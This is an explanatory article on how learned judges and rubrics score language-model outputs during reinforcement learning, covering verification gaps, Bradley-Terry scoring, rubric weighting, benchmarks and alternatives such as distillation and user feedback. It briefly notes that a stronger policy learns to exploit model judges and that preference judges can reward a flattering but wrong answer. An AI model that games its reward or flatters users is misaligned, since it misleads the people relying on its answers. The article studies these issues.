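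On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks carried out on a computer's command line, the usual method tied on 26.7% of comparisons and the averaged scores never tied. Breaking a tie is only useful if the new order is right. In one example, Kwok and colleagues compared a good and a bad attempt 100 times. The usual method ranked the good one higher 12 times and tied 88 times. The averaged 20-point score ranked it higher 77 times and lower 23 times. Deciding the usual method's ties by coin flip would have given about 56 right orderings, so the averaged score improved on that by about 21.

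The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a much older and weaker model than GPT-5.5. When it chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so this one captured a little over a third of the available gain.

Kwok and colleagues also used the scores as a reward. While training an 8-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, they added the judge's rating of the reasoning to the usual reward for a correct answer. If every rollout in a group is wrong, the correctness reward provides no learning signal for GRPO, so the judge's ratings determine the update. The policy reached a given accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. In a robotics task, where the judge scored progress during each attempt, the policy needed a little over half as many steps as it did without the judge's scores.

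### Whether checking is easier than producing

Gemini's success in checking GPT-5.5's work illustrates the generation-verification gap, the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the gap as the accuracy of the answers that a judge approves minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 40% of a model's answers are right, but 55% of the answers it approves are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. If the gap is zero, the model's verdicts contain no information that training could use. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task.

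Sudoku is the standard example of a problem that is much easier to check than to solve, and Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists it first. Solving a puzzle can take many attempts, but checking a finished 4-by-4 grid only means confirming that each of its 12 rows, columns and boxes contains the numbers 1 to 4. Song and colleagues gave 288 such puzzles to models from the Qwen-2 family. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and about 26% of the answers it approved were right. The three smaller models gained almost nothing from checking, so a task that is easier to check than to solve may not be easier for a given model to check. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' pre-training data included many examples of maths being checked but very few of sudoku. In practice, a short program can check a sudoku perfectly.

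It is less clear that a long proof is easier to check than to write. A reader doesn't need to come up with the central idea, but has to follow every step, and small error rates accumulate. If a judge wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 63% of flawless 100-step proofs. Shao and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers often declared flawed proofs valid. They identified the lack of a gap between the ability to verify proofs and the ability to generate them as the obstacle to further improvement, and their training created that gap.

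*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best inexpensive open-weight judges matched the strongest models on pass/fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring several verdicts to be unanimous made a pass more trustworthy, but a majority vote accepted more of the valid proofs.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check a proof with near certainty once it has been translated into code, so mistakes are most likely to come from the translation. The system described in *LeanSide* (2026), which translates students' proofs automatically, marked 15 of 56 fully correct proofs as wrong or incomplete.

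**A literature review** can take longer to check than to write. A model can write one in minutes, but Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that checking a single claim can take hours and that a report may contain hundreds. They asked specialists with PhD-level training to check AI-written reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the others. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four out of five hidden claims contained a planted error, so even if the specialists misjudged every sound claim, they must also have misjudged about 24% of the false ones.

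Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the specialists reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers. The better checkers must explain some of the rise, but it is also consistent with DeepSeek's experience that reviewing a specific criticism is easier than finding the fault unaided.

A model that checks facts from memory has even less information to judge by, because it may recognise a right answer only if it already knows it. On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model they tried. *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that this is because the facts tested were well covered in the training data, and that a gap does exist for other facts.

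**A business plan** can't be reliably checked when it is written. A judge can confirm that the revenue forecast adds up and that the costs are consistent from page to page, but whether the business will make money depends on customers and competitors and may take years to find out. Wei's closest example is a diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to test. Training a correctness judge for business plans therefore fails at the labelling step, because nobody can run eight alternative plans for the same company to label them.

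A judge could still learn which plans investors find convincing, but it would then be a judge of preference. Such judgments can contain useful information. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), small models wrote several stories and chose the best. GPT-5.2, the gold evaluator, preferred the chosen stories to the models' ordinary output, and the advantage grew with the number of stories they chose from. But readers can judge a story as soon as they read it, while investors' enthusiasm for a plan is only a forecast of its success.

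### Pooling weak judges

Developers who have several mediocre judges can combine them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses "gap" to mean the difference between how often at least one of a model's answers is right and how often the judge picks a right answer. A smaller gap is therefore better, and the term has nearly the opposite sense from the one Song and colleagues give it.

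Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, and 33 open judges were used to choose among the answers.

| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten judges that rank highly on a public benchmark | 69.1% |
| Most common answer, no judge | 72.2% |
| Weaver, a weighted combination of judges | 87.7% |
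| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

Averaging the ten judges did worse than taking the most common answer without a judge. The judges' accuracy varied widely, and a plain average gives the inaccurate ones as much weight as the accurate ones. Weaver, a method from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, weights each judge by its estimated accuracy and reduces the shortfall to 4.2 points.

The method can estimate each judge's accuracy with almost no labels, from how often the judges agree. In a simplified example, three judges vote "right" or "wrong" on answers of which half are right, and they make their mistakes independently. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 58%, and judges 2 and 3 on 56%. If all three judges are better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%, respectively. When judge 1 passes an answer that the other two reject, the answer has a 60% chance of being right,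 but a majority vote would discard it.

In practice, judges' mistakes are correlated. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge helped less because the judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. Their method needs a few labelled questions to estimate how often the model is right. One version also groups questions by the share of the model's answers that are right, which a developer without labels wouldn't know.

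Running all these judges on 100 answers takes far too much computation to repeat for every group of rollouts in a large training run. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce the combined score, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy with a small fraction of the computation. They used it to choose among finished answers and left its use in training a policy to future work.

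## Judges of preference, and written rubrics

Pooling judges, as Weaver does, helps only when a request has a right answer, and many don't. If a model writes two bedtime stories about a lighthouse, neither is right or wrong, but readers may still like one better. A preference judge predicts which one they will choose.

People also have preferences about answers to factual questions, and these can conflict with correctness. Suppose a shop owner's sales rose 50% last year and fell 50% this year, and the owner asks a model to confirm that sales are back where they started. One answer warmly agrees and adds encouraging advice. The other curtly replies that sales are down 25%, because 100 grew to 150 and then halved to 75. A correctness judge should pass only the second answer, but a preference judge trained on the choices of readers who skipped the arithmetic could well favour the first.

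The Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark separately measures how well a judge predicts people's preferences and how well it picks correct answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that GPT-4o scored 67.1% on preference and 57.6% on correctness. A judge they trained scored 68.3% and 66.7%, so it was about as good as GPT-4o at predicting preference but 9 points better at picking correct answers.

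### From comparisons to scores

A preference judge usually learns from comparisons of two answers, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each rollout. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns comparisons into numbers. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it by giving each answer a positive strength p. The probability that answer A beats answer B is A's share of their combined strength:

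P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An answer with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so the next step is to write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the judge's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. The training loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability that the judge gave to the answer people preferred.

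If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.2, the difference is 1. The probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If people had preferred the other answer, the same scores would give a loss of 1.31.

| Preferred answer's score minus the other's | Probability given to people's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
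| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

Training adjusts the judge to reduce the average loss. A pair that the judge ranks in the wrong order shifts its scores strongly towards the correct order, while a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect.

Developers usually build such a judge by adding a layer to a language model that outputs one number at the end of the answer, which makes it a scalar judge. Lambert advises training on the comparisons for a single pass, because further passes risk overfitting. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a second pass sometimes helped. Eight of their eighteen best judges were trained for two passes.

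Plain comparisons don't record how much better the preferred answer is. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss to capture this. If annotators rated two answers 5 and 2, for example, the margin could be 3. If the judge then scored the preferred answer only 1 point higher, the difference would count as −2. This would raise the loss from 0.31 to 2.13, and training would push the judge's scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

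The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. The scale therefore has no fixed zero, and a positive score doesn't mean that an answer is good. Scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable, because each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. A story that scores 1.2 is not necessarily better than an explanation of tax law that scores 0.2. This doesn't affect GRPO, which removes any shared constant when it subtracts the group's average, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to discard every answer below a fixed score.

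### One score for readers who disagree

Suppose 60% of readers prefer a story with a sad ending and 40% prefer a happy one. The score difference that best fits these choices is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. This difference is the same whether each reader wavers between the two, the readers form two camps with firm tastes, or the majority barely cares and the minority hates sad endings. A policy trained on this score learns to write sad endings for everyone.

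Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, criticise scalar judges for hiding the common disagreement between annotators. They cite a well-known set of Anthropic comparisons on which annotators agreed only about 63% of the time. At that level of agreement, if annotators choose independently, even a judge that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual label at most about 75% of the time.

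Wang and colleagues' alternative predicts a distribution of rewards. It uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators, to turn random noise into a reward in several steps. Repeating this with fresh noise gives a spread of rewards, which can form two clusters if an answer divides opinion. When they compared the results with repeated human ratings, the distributions tended to have more separate peaks where people disagreed more. GRPO needs one number per rollout, so a developer still has to reduce the distribution to a single value, such as the average or a lower, more cautious value. That choice determines how much weight the minority gets.

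### Judges that write before they score

Generative judges, which write out their verdicts, can also assess preference. The simplest kind needs no extra training. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that tells a model to act as an impartial judge, explain its assessment of two answers and then print A, B or C, where C means a tie.

Pairwise verdicts are awkward to use as rewards. A group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs, and the developer must still convert the wins into eight rewards. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this conversion introduces errors and makes training less stable. Its judge scores answers one at a time but learns from ordinary pairwise comparisons. During training, the judge assesses each answer in a pair several times, and an assessment of the preferred answer is reinforced only if it gives a score above the other answer's average.

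DeepSeek-GRM-27B, the main judge that Liu, Wang and colleagues built, can score one answer or several. It reads the request and the answers, writes down the principles that matter in this case, critiques the answers against them and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Training has two stages:

1. Language models judge answers whose ranking is already known. The team discards judgments that pick the wrong answer, as well as cases that the models always get right, and fine-tunes the judge on the rest.
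2. The judge becomes the policy in GRPO. It earns 1 if it gives the highest score to the answer labelled best, and −1 otherwise. Nobody labels the principles, so training reinforces whatever principles lead to the right verdict.

Writing its own principles doesn't always make a judge more accurate. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o without further training was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with its own. Gemma 2 27B, the Google model on which DeepSeek-GRM is based, improved from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles. It reached 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o, but the team used the known answers to select principles that had led to correct verdicts, so that figure is an upper estimate of what good principles can add.

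After training, the principles made a modest difference. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% across four benchmark scores, compared with 67.5% for a version that didn't write principles. A scalar judge with the same base model and compatible training data averaged 68.6%.

DeepSeek-GRM gained more from repeated judgments. A generative judge can write different principles on each attempt, whereas a scalar judge returns the same number every time. Adding up the scores from 32 attempts raised DeepSeek-GRM's average to 71.0%, and using a second judge to discard the less reliable half raised it to 72.8%. The sums also break ties, since they can range from 32 to 320 instead of from 1 to 10. This method requires 32 written judgments instead of one number. Even then, the scalar judge was still better at picking correct answers in Preference Proxy Evaluations, with 66.7% against 63.2%.

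Jian and colleagues also compared the two designs on identical training data. Their 8-billion-parameter scalar judge scored higher on the original RewardBench, an older benchmark for preference judges (86.3% against 84.3%), but the generative judge scored higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge (78.7% against 70.3%). Each judge then chose among eight answers to each prompt, and the generative judge's extra writing helped most when the answers were weak. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the answers, the generative judge's choices won 20.0% of comparisons with another model's answers, against 14.7% for the scalar judge's choices. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both judges' choices won about 59.9%.

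### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria for one task. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish it from a constitution, which applies the same criteria to every request. They use "principle" for a single dimension of quality, such as honesty. In their terms, the list that DeepSeek-GRM writes for each request is a rubric made of principles.

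They describe the relationship in terms of probability. A constitution is a prior distribution over criteria, P(R), and a rubric comes from the conditional distribution P(R | x) after a system has seen the request x. Most systems don't calculate these probabilities and simply produce one list. The methods differ in where the criteria come from and what they apply to:

- Fixed-principle methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, use the same criteria throughout.
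- Instance-specific methods write a new rubric for each request.
- Process-level methods apply criteria to individual steps of the reasoning.
- Self-evolving methods revise the criteria or the judge as the policy improves.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because correcting too quickly is dangerous.

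A language model turned this reference answer into seven criteria, each with a category. Gunjal and colleagues assign a weight of 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to pitfalls. They word pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the mistake earns the points. A judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

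Two invented answers illustrate how the rubric would score. Answer A recommends the right dose and explains the risks but leaves out the calculation. Answer B recommends 500 mEq but does everything else well.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
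| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Warns about correcting too quickly | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **5.3 in total** | **3.6 / 5.3 = 0.68** | **4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81** |

The answer with the wrong dose gets the higher reward because the formula and the calculation steps together outweigh the dose. The judge marked every criterion correctly, so a more capable judge wouldn't fix the problem. A developer could give the dose a much larger weight or make it a condition for any reward at all. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets the judge treat one error as decisive. This worked best overall in their experiments. It also requires fewer verdicts, since their rubrics average 7.5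 criteria and marking each criterion separately for 16 rollouts takes about 120 verdicts per question.

To find out what rubrics add, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
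| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first and last rows. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. But training on rubrics also raised scores on multiple-choice science questions, where a judge's preferences matter much less. In a separate test, removing the category labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the exact weights seem to matter less than the criteria.

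### Who writes the criteria

Physicians write good criteria but are too expensive to use for hundreds of thousands of tasks, so developers often have language models write them instead. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that model-written rubrics can make a judge less accurate. When Qwen3-8B followed its own rubrics, its accuracy on five areas of RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy barely changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%. In a sample of the smaller model's failures, the most common faults were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were too rigid or irrelevant (24.1%).

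Yue and colleagues blame this on the model writing each rubric from the request alone, so it couldn't anticipate which differences between the answers would matter. DeepSeek-GRM reads the answers before it writes its principles, which may be why the principles helped.

Rubrics written in advance can still work. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write rubrics from prompts alone and reused them for every rollout. They combined the rubric score with an overall rating and, where possible, checks in code. This combination raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score as a judge on RewardBench 2 from 66.3% to 78.1%. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, and the overall rating could compensate for a criterion missing from the rubric.

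### Between correctness and preference

Rubrics combine judgments of correctness and preference. Whether an answer recommends 150 mEq is a question of fact, but the choice of criteria and weights reflects someone's view of what makes a good answer. In the example above, the rubric effectively gives more weight to showing the method than to getting the dose right.

Gunjal and colleagues show that a programmatic check is a special case of a rubric. With one criterion, a weight of 1 and a mark that depends only on whether the final answer matches the key, the formula gives the usual reward of 1 or 0. At the other extreme, a criterion such as "the ending is moving" is purely a matter of preference. A rubric can also shift between the two during training. Shan and Shao describe a self-evolving system in which a vague instruction to ensure mathematical accuracy became a criterion that stated the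 answer, 144, which made the rubric an answer key.

The reward that Weng and colleagues use combines all three sources of judgment in one formula:

reward = (rubric score + code score + α × overall rating) / (2 + α)

Suppose a prompt asks for a product description of under 100 words that mentions the warranty. One rollout earns 0.8 on the rubric, passes one of two code checks (0.5) and gets an overall rating of 7 out of 10 (0.7). With α = 1, its reward is 2.0 / 3, or 0.67. Weng and colleagues reduced α during training, so the overall rating mattered less in later updates. Training with this reward raised Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks of writing and instruction following from 51.4 to 60.1.

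Rubrics also help with problems that have a right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes maths rubrics that penalise faulty steps even when the final answer is right. Such a rubric could catch the recipe solution that added instead of multiplying.

### How well preference judges do on tests

RewardBench 2, the benchmark from Malik and colleagues, contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u") and handling ties. In most areas, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The ties area uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favour one right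 answer over another. Malik and colleagues chose answers that they could classify as good or bad, so this leading test of preference judges includes few comparisons that depend only on preference.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar judge, scored highest in their own results, at 84.1%. It was weakest at following precise instructions, where it scored 66.3%. In May 2026, Weng and colleagues reached 85.1% by combining their reward with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but this lead came entirely from the ties area. In the other five areas, Skywork averaged 84.7% and their system 82.7%.

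In June 2026, Yue and colleagues reached 86.8% on those five areas by giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash a reusable set of written instructions for each area, developed from 100 labelled cases. They tested it only on the remaining cases, but the cases used for development may still have revealed the benchmark's conventions. For example, accuracy on safety rose from 68.0% to 96.4%, and what counts as a proper refusal is partly a matter of convention.

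Judges rank quite differently on long research reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) groups reports from AI research systems into 331 sets of two, three or four. The reports in each set are similar in length, so that a judge can't succeed by favouring longer ones.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench 2 | Best of two reports | Best of three reports | Average on reports |
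|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 84.1% | 68.1% | 66.7% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | scalar | 76.1% | 66.3% | 69.6% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | generative | 77.7% | 81.9% | 91.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | generative | 72.3% | 91.9% | 60.1% | 71.3% |

The last column also includes sets of four and the harder task of ranking all the reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average of the 19 models tested, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had the highest average of the scalar judges. Liu, Zhong and colleagues attribute the scalar judges' poor results to a lack of training on research reports. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest judges of late 2026 can do.

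The labels may also favour generative judges, because they came from language models applying detailed rubrics. One of these models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is closely related to the top-scoring judge. PhD students and graduates checked the sets, but removed only those where they completely disagreed with the models. Generative judges without rubrics did better at comparing reports than at scoring them separately, which is a drawback for a training run that needs a reward for every rollout.

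## Why larger training runs turn to learned judges

Learned judges make many mistakes on these tests, yet developers still train policies against them. The case for doing so has four steps:

1. More compute improves a policy only if there are more tasks of useful difficulty to score.
2. Programmatic checks cover only part of the work that people want done.
3. People cannot score rollouts at the volume of a large run.
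4. The remaining scores must therefore come from models.

### Running out of useful tasks

A policy can reach a point where it learns little more from the same training problems. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems. A further 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by only 0.49 points. From the same starting point, about 1,100 GPU-hours on newly generated problems raised it by 3.37 points.

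A growing training run needs new kinds of task as well as more examples of the same kind, such as the endless sorting exercises a short program can generate. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of task and tested them on 50 other kinds. The models trained on more kinds consistently did better, but each added kind needs its own way of scoring.

How difficult a training problem should be depends on the model being trained. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai chose maths and science problems for its model GLM-5 that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could. In June 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that tasks must also be easy to repeat in parallel. Coding tasks meet this condition, and DeepSeek can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once on a single cluster. But a model can't have the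 same negotiation with the same real customer eight times. A judge can score simulated negotiations instead, but the simulations may not be realistic.

The first step holds better late in a run than early. Khatri and colleagues kept improving their policy for 100,000 GPU-hours on one fixed set of problems. A larger model or a better training recipe can also improve performance without new tasks.

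### What programs can't check

Microsoft AI's training data for MAI-Thinking-1 shows how developers adapt tasks so that programs can check the answers. A third of the problems in its science and mathematics set began as proofs. Microsoft AI had a language model rewrite them as questions with a definite answer, because checking proofs directly would have required a stronger AI judge. Microsoft AI dropped proofs that it couldn't convert reliably and questions with no checkable answer.

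Rewriting a task so that its answer can be checked changes what the policy practises. For example, the task of proving that the first n odd numbers add up to n² might become finding the sum of the first 50 odd numbers, which is 2,500. The policy can get this right by adding them up, without learning why the rule holds.

Rule-based programs can misgrade even short answers. The American company Prime Intellect trained its 106-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-3 partly on 21,200 maths problems. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues report in *INTELLECT-3* that their rule-based checker rejected a significant number of correct answers, so they had a 7-billion-parameter correctness judge recheck every answer the checker marked wrong.

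Usable tasks are scarce even in software, which comes with tests. Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from GitHub. About 4.87 million met its basic requirements, which included a linked description of the problem and changes to the tests. Only 265,617 of those, or 5.5%, became working tasks with reliable tests. Many failed for practical reasons, such as old software that wouldn't install, so this figure reflects the difficulty of building checks more than any limit on what programs can check.

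Even in principle, tests can't fully check a whole program built from a general description. The Qwen Team at Alibaba points out in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that checking every feature could take hundreds of tests. Different designs also fail in different ways, which tests written in advance can't anticipate. Z.ai also uses reinforcement learning to train writing, translation and role-play, where a program can check the length or format but very little of the quality.

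### The cost of human scoring

Reflection AI's model Beam produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. If a person spent five minutes on each, scoring 100 million would take about 8.3 million hours. Finishing in four weeks would take about 52,000 people working 40 hours a week. Even at one minute per rollout, the work would take more than 10,000 people.

At $20 an hour, the five-minute version would cost about $167 million. The largest developers might be able to pay that, but experts in medicine or software charge far more. The scores would also have to arrive quickly. Microsoft AI, for example, discards any rollout from a policy version more than 40 updates old, so a rating that arrived after that would be useless. Tens of thousands of raters would also have to apply the same standard, since GRPO changes the policy in response to any difference in scores within a group.

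People can still label a sample of rollouts, and a preference judge extends their choices to the rest. The Qwen Team describes a trade-off among three properties: a score should be cheap enough for training, reflect what the user wants, and be hard for the policy to exploit. Expert review has the last two but is too expensive. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they capture only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges are cheap and capture more of it, but a stronger policy learns to exploit them.

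### More tasks that programs can check

One alternative is to expand the range of tasks that programs can score. Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments, each with one program that generates problems and another that checks answers. In a calculus environment, for example, the generator can choose a function and differentiate it, and the policy must recover the original. The checker has the original function, so it doesn't need to solve the problem. Once the policy gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the environment adds a harder level.

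The best argument for this approach is that reasoning learned on such exercises might carry over to tasks that programs can't score. The evidence is encouraging but covers a limited range. Training on all 400 environments improved results on benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic, although Zeng and colleagues hadn't designed the environments to resemble them. In a separate comparison, it beat training on an existing set of 103,000 maths problems by about 2 points. That set had cost about $138,000 to build and used about 127,000 GPU-hours.

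But all six benchmarks have checkable answers, so the results don't show whether sorting lists improves a policy's writing. Transfer can also be uneven. Microsoft AI found that adding science and maths problems improved its training on software and tool use, but the software and tool-use tasks neither helped nor harmed performance in science and maths. DeepSeek-R1's large gain on everyday requests came only in the stage that added preference judges. Zeng and colleagues leave creative writing and deep research to future work, partly because the difficulty of such tasks is hard to control.

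Building environments automatically is also difficult. Zeng and colleagues tried using leading language models, but the tasks were often ambiguous and the checkers fragile, so they built all 400 environments by hand. Microsoft AI generated more than 150 tool-use environments and 130,000 tasks from plain-English descriptions of settings such as travel booking. But it used a language-model judge to split each task into parts and grade them, so these environments increased the need for judges.

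Formal proof checking goes further within mathematics. If the policy writes its proof directly in Lean, the proof checker accepts or rejects it without a judge. The translation errors in LeanSide don't arise, because there is no prose to translate. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but they can do this once per problem instead of once per rollout. Both approaches weaken the second step of the argument, that programs cover only part of the work, but only for tasks with an exact specification.

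### Agreement and confidence as rewards

Another approach needs neither an answer key nor a judge. The policy attempts a problem several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Suppose five of eight rollouts produce the answer 12, two produce 9 and one produces 7. The first five each get a reward of 1, and the other three get 0.

If 12 is right, this works as well as an answer key. But if 9 is right, GRPO gives the five rollouts with the wrong answer an advantage of +0.77 each and the two with the right answer −1.29. In the tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, this method would have produced a wrong key for more than a quarter of the problems. A policy that learned to give its usual answer would have gained less than 4 points, far less than a perfect judge could have by choosing among the same answers. The gain could be larger if practice on the problems with a correct key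 also improved the policy on the others.

Agreement also requires answers that a program can match. Two good stories about a lighthouse won't be identical, so counting votes doesn't work for stories. A developer could instead reward the text that the policy itself gives the highest probability. This method can be applied to any kind of text, but it adds no outside information, so a policy that is confidently wrong becomes more confident.

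Microsoft AI uses agreement more cautiously, to clean its data. When its strongest solving model rarely reaches the recorded answer to a problem, a judge compares that answer with the model's most common one. If the judge prefers the model's answer, Microsoft AI drops the problem. The fourth step was that the remaining scores must come from judges. Agreement therefore weakens that step mainly for short-answer questions that the policy already tends to get right.

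### Copying from specialist teachers

In on-policy distillation, a student model generates its own rollouts, and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In Z.ai's version, each token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gives a token 30%, the advantage is +0.69 when the teacher gives it 60% and −1.10 when the teacher gives it 10%. Every token receives its own signal, so the method needs only one rollout per prompt and no judge.

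Z.ai uses this as the last stage of training GLM-5. Versions of the model from earlier in training serve as teachers, to help it recover skills it lost in later stages. DeepSeek relies on the method more heavily. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped the stage in which its previous model had trained on all kinds of task together. It now trains more than ten specialists separately and distils them into one student.

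A student model trained to copy its teachers can miss some of what they could do. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter students on maths problems. The students reached 96–103% of their teachers' scores on tests similar to the training problems, but on harder contests they scored 2–16% below the model they had started from. With a stronger, 32-billion-parameter teacher, the student still finished 3.7% below its starting score on those contests. Only a capable teacher combined with broader training data eliminated the loss.

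Reinforcement learning caused more forgetting in these experiments than copying a teacher did. The specialist teachers, which were trained with reinforcement learning, lost an average of 11.4 points on the harder contests, while the students that copied them lost 8.6. Forgetting is therefore a poor reason to prefer judges over teachers.

A better objection is that someone has to train the teacher model first. DeepSeek trained its specialists with reinforcement learning, some with rewards from judges. Distillation can let a developer avoid using judges if a stronger model already exists, but it can't produce the first model that does a task well.

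### Feedback from users

People already assess a vast number of answers for free when they accept a change to their code, ask for a correction or give up. This is the most direct challenge to the third step, the claim that people can't score answers at this volume. The Qwen Team collected coding sessions and labelled stretches of the model's work as positive, neutral or negative according to the user's reaction. They then trained the model to make the positive stretches more likely and the negative ones less likely. The model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 28.1% against 14.8% on an internal benchmark.

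The negative stretches were still useful, since even work that a user rejected contained a lot of competent code. When the team gave these stretches zero weight in ordinary fine-tuning, the average score on three software benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%.

Users can't easily replace a judge within a reinforcement learning run, though. They normally see one attempt at each request, whereas GRPO needs several, and few would rate eight versions of the same change. Their reactions also arrive only after release and can be ambiguous, since "try again" could mean that the code failed or that the user had changed their mind. The Qwen Team's experiment learned from recorded sessions, which avoids the need for several attempts at each request, but the policy doesn't get scores for new attempts as it improves. Microsoft AI takes requests from the logs of its Copilot assistant and uses trained judges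 to score the new answers.

### What developers say they use

The announcement of Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives maths and competitive programming as examples of verifiable tasks and research reports as an example of non-verifiable ones. *Born To Be Agentic*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that known solutions or unit tests supplied the reward in maths and coding, while the model scored its own work on other tasks.

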